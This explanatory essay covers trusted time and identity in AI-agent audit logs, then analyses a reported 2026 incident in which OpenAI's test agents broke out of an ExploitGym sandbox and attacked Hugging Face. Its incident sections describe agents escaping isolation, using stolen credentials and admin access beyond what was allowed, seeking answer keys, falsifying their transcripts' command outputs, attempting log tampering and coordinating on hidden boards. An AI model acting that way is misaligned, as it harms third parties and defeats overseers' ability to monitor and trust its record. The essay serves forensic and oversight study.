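# Trusted time and verifiable identity in the audit logs of AI systems

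## What a log entry claims

An audit log is a record of events that an organisation keeps so that people can later establish what happened, when, and who did it. Accountants and network engineers relied on such records long before AI agents began producing them. An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions (send an email, edit a file, delete data) as well as write text. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and usually writes its log. After an accident or an attack, investigators have to match the harness's log against the logs of every mail server, database and login system that the agent reached. They can do this only if the times in the logs are comparable and the names can be traced to a known organisation, person, device or piece of software.

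Take one invented line from a harness's log:

> 14:03:07 UTC, agent A deleted table T

Suppose a log entry records that agent A deleted table T at 14:03:07 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the international reference for clocks). Anyone who relies on the entry accepts four claims: that the deletion occurred, that it occurred at that time, that agent A did it, and that nobody has changed the entry since. Any one of these can be false while the others hold. For instance, an engineer may have deleted the table using the agent's password.

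Whether the deletion occurred is the easiest of the four claims to check, provided a second record exists. The harness may have logged a command that the database then refused, so an investigator checks the database's own log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, holds that an auditor must know who wrote each record, and borrows a distinction from an international auditing standard between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event that happened is in the record). The database's log can confirm that this deletion occurred. Completeness is harder to confirm because no log field reveals an event that nobody recorded. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that in conventional logging the party under scrutiny writes, stores and displays the evidence about itself.

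### Clocks and the ordering rule

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. No two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate, and the rate shifts with temperature and age, so every clock runs slightly fast or slow. Engineers call this drift and measure it in parts per million (ppm). A clock with a drift of 20 ppm gains or loses 20 microseconds every second, or about 1.7 seconds a day. Investigators care about the clock error that builds up at this rate, meaning the difference between what the clock shows and UTC at a given moment.

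Twenty ppm is a realistic figure, but some clocks drift more. *bittide* (2025), a paper on a computer system with adjustable clocks, lists its oscillators as accurate to within 8 ppm at first, but off by up to 98 ppm once extreme temperatures and other conditions are included. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge put most computer clocks within about 50 ppm. At that rate, two computers that drift in opposite directions are almost nine seconds apart after a day, according to course notes from Rutgers University. Wristwatches do about as well. A lecturer on another University of Cambridge course showed two that had gained 84 and 108 seconds in 34 days. Extra decimal places in a timestamp don't correct for drift, since a clock can count in nanoseconds and still be seconds away from UTC.

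Computers therefore correct their clocks regularly against a time server on the network, which shrinks the error without removing it. So a timestamp is best read as the middle of an uncertainty interval, the range of true times within which the event could have happened. Suppose event a has the timestamp C(a) from a clock whose error is at most e(a), and event b has the timestamp C(b) from a clock whose error is at most e(b). The latest true time for a is C(a) + e(a), and the earliest for b is C(b) − e(b). From the timestamps alone, a certainly preceded b only if the latest time for a comes before the earliest time for b, which is the same as

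C(b) − C(a) > e(a) + e(b).

In words, the gap between the timestamps must exceed the sum of the clock errors.

In the case of table T, agent A's machine last corrected its clock a day ago, and at 20 ppm it may be 1.7 seconds off. Its log shows only whole seconds, which can add almost one second of error, so the bound is 3 seconds, rounded up. The other servers correct their clocks constantly but also log whole seconds, so their bound is 1 second each. If the login server has an entry at 14:03:12 in which an engineer withdraws agent A's permission to touch the database, the gap between the two entries is 5 seconds. That is more than the combined error of 4 seconds, so the rule is satisfied. The deletion came no later than 14:03:10 and the withdrawal no earlier than 14:03:11, so agent A still had its permission when it deleted the table.

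The backup server logged the end of its copy of table T at 14:03:05. Here the gap is 2 seconds, less than the same 4, so the rule fails. The backup may have finished as late as 14:03:06, and the deletion may have come as early as 14:03:04. Nobody can tell from these timestamps whether the copy finished before or after the table was deleted.

The word "certainly" also depends on the bounds being correct. If agent A's crystal were as poor as the worst case in the *bittide* specification, its clock could be off by 8.5 seconds after a day without correction, and the example that passed would fail as well.

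Some systems have the rule built in, such as AWS's *ClockBound*, which gives each event an earliest and a latest possible time so that software can compare these windows across machines. *Spanner* (2012) describes a similar, earlier system in Google's worldwide database. Its clock service returned an interval instead of a single time and could test whether a given moment had definitely passed. Google's engineers assumed a drift of 200 ppm, well above what most quartz clocks show, and had each machine check the time every 30 seconds, which kept the uncertainty between about 1 and 7 milliseconds. The database waited until a change's timestamp was definitely in the past before showing the change to anyone, so any transaction that began afterward was sure to get a later timestamp. Few logs of AI agents come from machines run with this much care, and if a log has no error bound, an investigator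 can't fill in the right-hand side of the inequality.

### Order without clocks

Some events can be ordered without a clock. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a relation called happened-before with three conditions. If events a and b belong to the same process (a single sequence of steps) and a comes first, then a happened before b. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a happened before b. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c. Two events are called "concurrent" if neither happened before the other, even though they may be hours apart. The term means only that neither could have influenced the other through the messages in the system.

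A reply must come after the message it answers, whatever the clocks show. The Cambridge notes give the example of one user who makes a statement and another who answers it. Both computers synchronise their clocks, but the first runs slightly ahead, so the answer gets an earlier timestamp than the statement and sorting by time puts it first. The sensible conclusion is that the clocks disagree. By the same reasoning, if the harness logged the delete command at 14:03:07 and the database logged its arrival at 14:03:06, the command still came before its arrival, and the investigator has learned that the two clocks disagree.

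The method depends on matching each receipt to the right message, which is easy only if messages carry identifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when one agent gives a task to another, the log entry should include identifiers for that task and the task it came from. An investigator can then follow these links to recover which request led to which, even if every timestamp is wrong. Happened-before means only that one event *could* have influenced another, so an agent that deleted a table after receiving an instruction might have deleted it anyway.

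Lamport turned the relation into a clock of sorts, now known as a logical clock, which counts events instead of seconds. Each process adds one to its counter at every event. Each message carries the sender's counter, and the receiver takes the larger of that number and its own, then adds one. The numbers in an example from the Cambridge notes fit table T well enough:

| Process | Event | Counter |
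|---|---|---|
| Agent | reads its task | 1 |
| Agent | sends the delete command | 2 |
| Database | receives the command | 3 |
| Database | sends a notice to a monitoring program | 4 |
| Monitoring program | starts up | 1 |
| Monitoring program | receives the notice | 5 |
| Agent | takes its next step | 3 |

The numbers always rise along the chain from the agent's task to the notice. When no chain of messages links two events, the numbers don't show which happened first. The monitoring program's start is numbered 1 and the command's arrival 3, but no message links them, and the program may well have started after the command arrived. The agent's next step and the database's first event are both numbered 3. Lamport broke such ties with a fixed ranking of the processes. This puts all events in a single total order, which he described as "somewhat arbitrary", so an investigator can't treat it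 as a chronology.

A refinement, the vector clock, keeps one counter for every process. The notice leaves the database with the list (2, 2, 0), for two events at the agent, two at the database and none at the monitoring program. The program's start has the list (0, 0, 1). Each list has a larger number than the other in at least one position, which shows that the events are unrelated. Vector clocks can therefore detect that two events have no causal order, but they cannot show which happened first. A count of events also cannot give a date. Rutgers University's *The Limits of Physical Time* covers hybrid clocks alongside the others. Hybrid clocks attach a counter to an ordinary clock reading to get both causal order and an approximate time, which is only as accurate as the underlying clock.

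Lamport also described how this numbering can put events in the wrong order. A person makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on a different computer. The second request can get the lower number because the system has no record of the call. The same problem arises when someone copies one agent's output by hand into another agent's instructions. To order any two events that no recorded message connects, investigators have to rely on physical clocks, despite their errors.

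### Hashes, signatures and certificates

None of this is any use if someone edits the line afterwards. The basic tool for detecting edits is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing "table T" to "table S" gives the line a completely different hash, so anyone who noted the original hash can detect the edit. But whoever can rewrite the line can usually recompute a hash stored next to it. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, has the same weakness unless somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash.

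A digital signature relies on a private key, which is a secret number the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Signing software computes the hash of the line and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the line and the key. If someone edits the line, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a new signature that passes.

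A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner, so it is paired with a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a named party for a stated period. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues the certificate, and the verifier's software comes with a list of the authorities it accepts. If a thief copies the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires, but this protects only those who check for a revocation. Signatures made before the theft are still sound, but a verifier can't pick them out by date alone, because the date normally comes from the signer's own clock and a thief can write any date. The verifier needs outside evidence such as a timestamp token, a third party's signed statement that the data existed by a certain time.

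A valid signature on a log entry proves that someone or something used a particular private key to sign exactly those words. It does not prove who used the key, or why. A thief, a colleague with access to the same machine and the harness itself would all produce the same signature. A signature also doesn't make the entry true, because a harness can sign a false entry as easily as a correct one.

### From a name to an actor

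People often confuse identification, authentication, authorisation and attribution. Identification is putting forward a name, as the line does with "agent A". Authentication is proving a right to that name, usually by showing control of a password or key. Authorisation is permission to perform the action. Attribution, which is what investigators want, is establishing which organisation, person, device or software actually carried out the action.

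The first three can all succeed while attribution fails. The most common reason is a shared credential, which is one password, key or token that several people or programs use. *Five Primitives* describes the extreme case, in which a company lets an agent work with an employee's own credential. Every later log then records the agent's actions under the employee's name. The name is valid, the password is correct and the permission is real, but a reader of the logs cannot tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

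Authorisation can also fail on its own. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, a permission that a person approved beforehand on a separate authorisation server. For one such email, the agent's log has an entry for a confirmation by the user "alvarez" in the chat window, but the server has no grant. Under a draft standard that Zhao cites from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. The records show only that the chat window registered a confirmation under Alvarez's account, not what Alvarez understood or intended.

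A second email in the same case complied, and its records show how an investigator can use time and identity together. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's entry is stamped 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. By the ordering rule, the three seconds between approval and entry establish their order only if the two clocks' errors add up to less than three seconds. But the agent's entry also names the grant, which it could hardly have done before the server issued it, so the approval came before the entry regardless of the clocks. This doesn't prove that the approval came before the email, because an agent could write its entry after sending. To establish that, the investigator needs the gateway's time, four seconds after the approval, and bounds on the errors of the gateway's and server's clocks.

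Delegation, in which one party authorizes another to act on its behalf, puts more parties between a request and the logged action. If agent A asks agent B to delete a file, the log of the deletion may name only B. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, would have each entry record who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one executed it and under whose authority. It treats a summary such as "the agent decided X" as a loss of evidence, because the reader can no longer tell whether the decision was delegated or the agent made it alone. *Auditable Agents* (2026) compared the tools developers use to monitor running agents and found that they addressed neither who was responsible for an action nor whether the evidence was intact.

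### Time and identity need each other

A certificate is valid only between two dates, so anyone who uses one to check an identity needs a clock. In *Accurate secure system time is vital for DNSSEC and vice versa*, the Dutch domain registry SIDN lists checking digital signatures and merging logs from several servers among the tasks that require accurate time. But a computer generally gets the time from a server on the network, and it should first check a certificate to make sure that the server is genuine. A speaker at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source software conference, called this an "interesting circular dependency".

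The circle causes trouble when a machine starts with its clock unset. The IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, the 2020 standard for authenticating time servers, acknowledges that such a machine may sometimes have to trust a certificate that looks expired or not yet valid. An attacker who has stolen the private key for an expired certificate could then present that certificate and set the machine's clock, because the machine cannot tell that the certificate has expired. The false time could make other expired certificates look current.

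The standard offers only partial remedies. A machine can save the time to disk at intervals and reject any certificate that expired before the last saved time. It can check that the time it receives falls within the validity period of the server's certificate, though a careful attacker would choose a time that does. It can also ask several servers, so that an attacker who controls a minority of them cannot set the clock. A battery-powered clock, or a person who types in roughly the right time, is a simpler way to avoid the circular dependency. In each case the machine relies on something it already trusts, such as a saved time or a majority of servers, and so does any log that depends on the machine's clock and certificates.

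### Five kinds of actor

Even with sound clocks and keys, the name "agent A" doesn't fully identify who deleted table T, because an AI action may involve five kinds of actor: the organisation that operates the agent and usually answers for it; the person who set the task or approved the step; the device that ran the code; the software, meaning a particular model and version of the harness; and the agent instance, meaning one particular run of the agent. If ten copies of agent A were running that afternoon with the same model and key, the entry could refer to any of them.

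Evidence that identifies one kind of actor rarely works for another. A certificate may name a company or a server, and a login account usually stands for a person. Devices and software can be identified by attestation, a report signed by hardware that states which device it is and what software it has loaded. Software can change while its name stays the same, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to attest agents again whenever the agent or its underlying model changes.

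Instances are the newest of the five and the least settled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers fine enough to separate one instance from its otherwise identical peers, but this doesn't settle where an instance ends. The Rutgers notes describe an older form of the question, the "reincarnation problem", which asks whether a process that crashes and restarts is the same process or a new one. Most systems treat it as new because it may have lost its memory of what it had done. An agent that restarts halfway through a task with its notes intact but under a new identifier could reasonably count as the same instance or a new one. Many logs don't identify the instance at all. The sample entries in Zhao's email case, which are more careful than most, include the user's account and the version of the agent's software, but neither the device nor the instance.

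## The Hugging Face intrusion: finding whose agents acted

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, private code and some data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Neither company knew this when Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. They worked it out a week later, largely by accident, while discussing which credentials to cancel.

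OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment without direct internet access. On 8 July, agents got past the isolation. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions and went looking for them there. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. In a joint review with the evaluator METR, Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

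### What each company knew

OpenAI had some of the evidence needed to identify the agents before the intrusion began. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, the program that supplies software packages to OpenAI's research machines. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought Artifactory down, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, and tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

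When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but still knew almost nothing about who was behind the intrusion. The company blamed an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a harness for security research, and wrote that it did not know which model the framework used. It suggested that the model could be either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one (which anyone can download) without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI had deliberately set up with weaker safeguards for the test.

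On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. At the time, neither company suspected that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls from accounts that belonged to Artifactory. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. An attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert. OpenAI describes this attack as separate from the events at Hugging Face, and at first nothing about it indicated that there was another victim.

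Agents had been storing files in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. During the clean-up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The hint came when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its own systems had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

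The matching credentials alone would not have shown whose agents acted. The agents had left stolen keys in public places, so a third party could have held copies, and OpenAI writes only that the match made a single incident possible. The hostname and the storage account are stronger evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use both. The companies did not need a certificate or a synchronised clock to make the connection, because they compared secrets and names that probably only one intruder had.

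On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the attack. This was about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Other companies that wanted to search their own logs still had little information to guide them. Three days later, Fortune (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the intrusion.

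### Valid names, wrong actors

Many of the names in the two companies' logs were misleading because they were genuine. At OpenAI, many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with one shared credential so that agents could install packages. The credential also allowed the agents to write files, so they could set up their first message board without stealing anything. On 26 June they used it to obtain administrator rights and then created accounts of their own, including one named "minizfe78".

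The shared credential is less useful for explaining the attack on Hugging Face itself, because OpenAI withdrew it from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. From 8 July the agents exchanged messages through a part of Artifactory that required no login, according to Willison's timeline. Artifactory's log would therefore show one name for many agents before the rebuild and often no name after it. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

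Hugging Face's logs had a different problem. The agents passed identification, authentication and authorisation checks using credentials that weren't their own, so attribution failed. Hugging Face users can create tokens, which work like passwords for programs. On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset, all with permission to upload, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. An upload with such a token looks like the work of its owner, and these owners had no part in the attack. Once inside, the agents collected credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's own servers, so that later actions could look like the company's routine traffic. One agent used stolen signing material to forge a token, then used that token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

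Network addresses were not much better, because anyone who traced the connections back from Hugging Face would have reached other victims. The agents worked mainly from an outside sandbox, a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. OpenAI also counted four accounts at four outside services that its models had entered with leaked credentials. The models used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage.

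### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail because its responders retrieved some of the agents' sandbox logs while stopping the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of the method. Investigators matched the sandbox log entries to individual commands and to answers that agents had submitted to the test. They then compared these with Hugging Face's own records, mainly from its dataset-processing servers and its API, which provided a second record of actions that reached the platform.

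The result covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how uneven the campaign was:

| Day | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
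| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs, so the true number of actions may be higher.

The logs were hard to read, partly because the agents had encrypted much of their code. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and deciphered most of the encrypted code. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the events were also full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malware.

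Hugging Face published the reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July and soon corrected parts of it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes. The most important, made on 30 July, concerned third parties. An unknown third party had deployed the program labelled CyberGym in the outside sandbox. CyberGym is the name of a public security benchmark, but this program had an entry point that the original does not have. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test. In both cases, the software's name had wrongly suggested which organisation was behind it.

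The same edit softened a claim about motive. Hugging Face had described the five customer datasets that the agents opened as answer keys, but now said only that their names and contents suggested a connection to the benchmarks. It also distinguished the length of the recovered campaign, about four and a half days, from the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, about two and a half days.

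Hugging Face could not tell which model had done what, but OpenAI could because it had the transcripts. OpenAI's report says the agents sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to alter the record of their tool use affected the logs OpenAI uses for monitoring. The report attributes the main chain of compromises to the unreleased research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had smaller roles. One created a repository with a leaked user credential, another ran code on a different Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

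### Traces in public, and the activity in May

Outsiders later found a large part of the evidence on the open web. The work behind Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, dated 25 September 2026, began with three people at the startup Parse, who had learned that OpenAI agents tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of those visits, they found shortened web links containing encoded fragments of scripts. One series of links decoded to a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. The team then scanned millions of links from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads.

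A shortened link doesn't show who created it. The researchers attributed the links to the attackers because of what they contained and when they appeared, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out someone who had copied the agents' code. The attribution became much firmer when Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched artifacts from its own investigation. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which contained stolen credentials and had been public for more than two months. The company said it had revoked those credentials in July.

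Earlier activity is harder to connect to the July intrusion. OpenAI's report describes an agent in a training run on 13 May that used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents found six such tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay program there. OpenAI writes that it has no evidence of a connection and that the May activity came from an unrelated research workload. The July intrusion did involve the same platform, the same kind of credential and a search for missing material.

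This is probably right about the agent instances, but the models are harder to separate. The research agents that built the July message board had gone through training while agents were already using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that model had access to messages that earlier models had left. The agents of May and July therefore had the same operator, and the later ones may have learned from the earlier ones, though this is a weaker claim than saying the same agents acted twice.

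Public wikis provide a second body of evidence. In a separate timeline, Willison dates the first test edits to 11 May and the first posts on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for developers, to 24 May. Agents made about 13,000 edits there in the week from 16 June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names. The agents chose these names themselves and said that they were OpenAI's, but anybody could have typed that. The attribution is firm for DSEWiki because OpenAI has acknowledged that incident, which it had not disclosed at the time (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

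The evidence is weaker for other sites. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* attributes most of another set of messages to the wiki agents, citing shared web destinations, identifiers and outside services. The identifiers are stronger evidence than the destinations, because two groups of agents with the same tasks could visit the same destinations. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but had not linked most of the new sites to any company.

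*Swarm traces* places the June visitors to Parse in the same group as the wiki agents. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think a separate group attacked Hugging Face, because the wiki agents had permission to use the web and the attackers had to get past their isolation first.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its most direct change to credentials before the attack, when it withdrew the shared one. After 20 July it removed Artifactory from that research environment. The plan of action in its technical report concentrates on stricter network limits, stronger isolation and more monitoring, and does not mention giving each agent its own credential. This is a notable gap, because the report lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that the old controls were supposed to address.

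Under the plan, OpenAI is setting up the same basic monitoring across its research environments, covering identity and access systems, networks and administrative functions, with extra sensors on individual machines. It is also building a tool that can find and stop test runs by type of workload, type of agent or task. The tool requires records of each run's category, but not necessarily of which run sent a given request.

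Another change is to have software monitor the models' written reasoning and actions and page staff about serious concerns at any hour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have made a search for the operator unnecessary, because each transcript a monitor reads is already linked to the run that produced it. But OpenAI was assessing its own monitors, and it already knew what the agents went on to do. The plan also covers who decides on notifying affected parties.

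### Which identity measures would have helped

Better checking of tokens at Hugging Face would have achieved little, because the tokens were valid. Shorter lifetimes would have helped more. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, and if the 14 leaked tokens had expired before 10 July, the agents would have had to find another way in. But expiry doesn't help identify an intruder. It also works poorly against one who is already inside a server and can collect a new credential whenever the old one expires. Some of the credentials the agents took from Hugging Face's servers were temporary.

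If each agent had used a separate credential and Artifactory had refused every request without one, OpenAI's responders could have traced a suspicious request to a particular run. This would not have directly helped Hugging Face, which saw only its own users' tokens and the addresses of outside services. Certificates that name each agent's operator would not have directly helped it either, because an agent using someone else's token doesn't need to show its own certificate.

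Decoy credentials are more promising, and OpenAI's plan includes "deception-based tripwires". A fake token that exists only inside OpenAI's research environment would point to that environment as soon as someone tried it, as long as the operators of the service that received it knew whom to tell. A fake token in a public dataset would be less informative, because anyone might have picked it up.

The quickest improvement would have been to compare records, which needs no new identity technology. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, Hugging Face could have sent it a list of the accounts, hostnames and stolen credentials in its evidence, for OpenAI to look up in its own records. At least some of those records presumably existed by then, because OpenAI's later table of events gives times to the minute for 10 to 13 July. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the Artifactory hostname,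 or whether the name would have meant anything to an outsider. But OpenAI would have recognised it, and the two companies might have found the connection three days sooner.

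## The Hugging Face intrusion: ordering actions without timestamps

Each transcript that OpenAI used to tell its models apart lists one agent instance's reasoning, commands and results in order. But the copies it gave to outside investigators had only an approximate start and end time, not a time for each action, and many of the runs lasted for days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to work out from other evidence when actions happened and who had written tens of thousands of messages.

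Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and a copy of the agents' main message board. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory by creating folders whose names were the messages. To share a file, an agent cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each one, so the copy contained about 1.2 million entries. The investigators sorted these into more than 70,000 messages and files.

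Posts on the board had timestamps, but reading a message, running a command or attacking a server left no entry there. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover when each action happened with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated it.

### Estimating the times

The method starts from moments when an agent saw the real time. It might have run a command that prints the date, or received a reply from a web server that included the current time (often because it had reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to). Transcripts contain many other dates, so a script accepted a time only if it came from the right kind of command and result. It also rejected times that fell outside the transcript's start and end or contradicted the order of its steps. Near the beginning of a transcript, the investigators sometimes used the timestamp on the agent's first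 post to the board instead.

Between two known times, they spread the steps evenly. If step m happened at time T(m) and step n at time T(n), the estimate for a step k between them is

T(k) = T(m) + (k − m)/(n − m) × (T(n) − T(m)).

For example, suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00:00 at step 100 and 10:10:00 at step 140. Forty steps took ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each, so the estimate for step 110 is 10:02:30. This estimate can be wrong because steps take different amounts of time. If a single command after step 105 ran for eight minutes and the other 39 intervals split the remaining two minutes evenly, step 110 happened at about 10:08:28, about six minutes later than estimated.

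The investigators could not interpolate times for steps before the first known time or after the last. They extended the line to those steps only if at least four known times lay nearby and fitted it well. Otherwise, they spread the steps out to the transcript's approximate start or end. They also had to adjust for resets, in which an agent's container (the closed-off environment where its commands ran) went back to an earlier state and some of the transcript disappeared. OpenAI redacted the details of that adjustment, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole calculation.

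The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time, estimating it from the known times around it, and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, the 90th percentile was about one minute, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the fifth worst by about 20 minutes.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Known times tend to cluster, and the investigators tested only those with another known time on each side, so the results mostly cover stretches where estimating was easy. Wijk and colleagues warn that an estimate may be off by hours where known times are scarce, or near the start or end of a transcript.

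OpenAI provided a second check by retrieving exact times for 20 actions. For ten of these, an agent had seen the time, and the times in the transcripts were correct to within a few seconds. This suggests that the clocks the agents saw were reasonably accurate. The other ten fell between known times, and their estimated times were correct to within a few minutes. This second group is a fairer test of the estimates for ordinary actions, but with only ten actions, the true share of larger errors could still be as high as a quarter.

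### Which of two actions came first

Suppose the method puts one agent's command at 14:03:00 and another agent's at 14:03:20. By the ordering rule, the first certainly came before the second only if the 20 seconds between them exceed the sum of the two errors. Two median errors already add up to 24 seconds. The median is also a poor bound, because half of the errors are larger. A more cautious investigator would need a much longer gap:

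| Error allowed for each time | Gap needed between the two | Share of tests within that error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | more than 24 seconds | 50% |
| 1 minute | more than 2 minutes | 90% |
| 5 minutes | more than 10 minutes | 99.8% |
| 9 hours | more than 18 hours | all |

The estimated order of the two commands is still more likely than the reverse, but it is not reliable enough to support an account of who copied whom.

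The estimates are good enough to put the main stages of the attack in order. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 UTC on 10 July. At around 04:40 the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data. Another agent ran its own code on the company's servers at about 16:00, and many agents stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July. The shortest gap between these stages is nine and a half hours, far more than ten minutes. But if the times on both sides of a gap could each be wrong by nine hours, only the first gap would be long enough to establish the order.

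The investigators could order some actions without a clock. The agent that found the credentials, which called itself 38148c, also uploaded the dataset, so a single transcript shows the order of both actions. When the investigators could find both the writer and a reader of a message, they could use the happened-before relation to order the two agents' actions.

Where neither a long gap nor a message settled the order, Wijk and colleagues left some conclusions open. For example, several agents learned to make their transcripts show a false output for a command. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] announced a way of doing this, and others adopted it. (The investigators wrote "[big]" in place of a part of the name that OpenAI had redacted.) At least three agents seem to have managed it slightly earlier, but their methods didn't spread, perhaps because they advertised them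 less well. The investigators write that the timestamps could also be wrong, in which case these agents may not have been earlier.

A search of the transcripts also turned up a much earlier case, apparently from before the message board existed. The investigators think this is a mistake: the transcript may be out of order, the estimated time may be far off, or the agent may not have falsified anything. They are probably right, but they judged the timestamp by whether it fit the story they expected. Better timestamps would have let them test that story.

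To prove that it had broken into its target, an agent had to retrieve a secret string called a flag. It is also unclear where the agents got the idea of calculating the flags instead. Within an hour of the main board's first message, a post there suggested that agents could work out the flags from public information. Agents discussed the same idea on a smaller board that was in use about five hours before the main one, but the investigators don't know when the agents wrote those messages. They could have come after the post on the main board.

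Timing also served as evidence of cause. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had all gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This suggests that the volunteers had crashed their own runs, but the investigators did not have a chance to confirm it.

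### Names on an open message board

Messages were easy to date, but it was hard to tell who wrote them because the board had no login and the only name on a message was whatever its writer had typed. One agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone".

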